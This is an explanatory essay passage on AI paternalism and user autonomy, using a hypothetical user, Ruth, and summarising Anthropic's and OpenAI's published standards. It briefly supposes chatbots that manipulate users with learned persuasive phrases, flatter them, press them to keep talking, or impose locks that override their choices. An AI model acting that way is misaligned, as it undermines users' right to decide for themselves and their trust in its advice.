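A system that decides for someone can be right most of the time and still do harm. Suppose that on seven nights out of ten, stopping would make Ruth better off by 1 point. On the other three she has had a terrible day and badly needs to laugh, so stopping would make her worse off by 3 points. A nightly lock would be right 70 per cent of the time but leave her 2 points worse off overall (7 − 9 = −2). If a minute's wait instead led her to stop on four of the seven nights and none of the three, she would gain 4 points, less the nuisance of waiting. The wait does better because Ruth can recognise the exceptional nights. If stopping on those nights made her worse off by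 only 1 point, the lock would also score 4.

Friction can work against people's interests. Thaler calls friction that keeps people from what they want "sludge," such as having to phone to cancel a subscription that took one click to start. Advice can be forceful too. People readily follow personal advice from chatbots, so a system that had learned which phrases persuade Ruth might change what she does more often by advising her than by making her wait.

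### What developers have published

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, the company says it wants Claude to consider what a user is asking for, the goals behind the request, and the user's long-term flourishing, while respecting the user's right to make decisions about their own life. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way.

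Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to encourage people to use or rely on it excessively if this isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but this changes if they have said they want to improve their skills. Claude has to infer what a person would endorse, and Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. For guidance on what is good for people, Anthropic refers to humanity's accumulated wisdom, according to which flattery and manipulation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful.

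Anthropic hopes that people will leave conversations feeling better off, but the experiments with flattering chatbots suggest that this feeling is an unreliable measure of success.

OpenAI revised its public standard, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists "human agency" among the Model Spec's five core values, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

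OpenAI distinguishes faithfulness to people's intentions from literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets them correct it. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, a model should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

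Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot at nine that she wants to stop at midnight, and at midnight asks it for another story about bridges. Under either company's standard, the chatbot could reasonably remind her of what she said and ask whether she has changed her mind. If she says she has, the emphasis on her right to choose seems to favour telling the story. That would satisfy Berlin, but it would let her momentary preference cancel a request she may have made precisely to bind herself. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example like Ruth's would be more instructive.

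Both companies are describing their aims. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits something similar about its current models. Publishing the standards is still useful. OpenAI's earlier post *our approach to the model spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them the way it does so that they can question it. If a chatbot pressed Ruth to keep talking after midnight, she could point to the published standard and complain.
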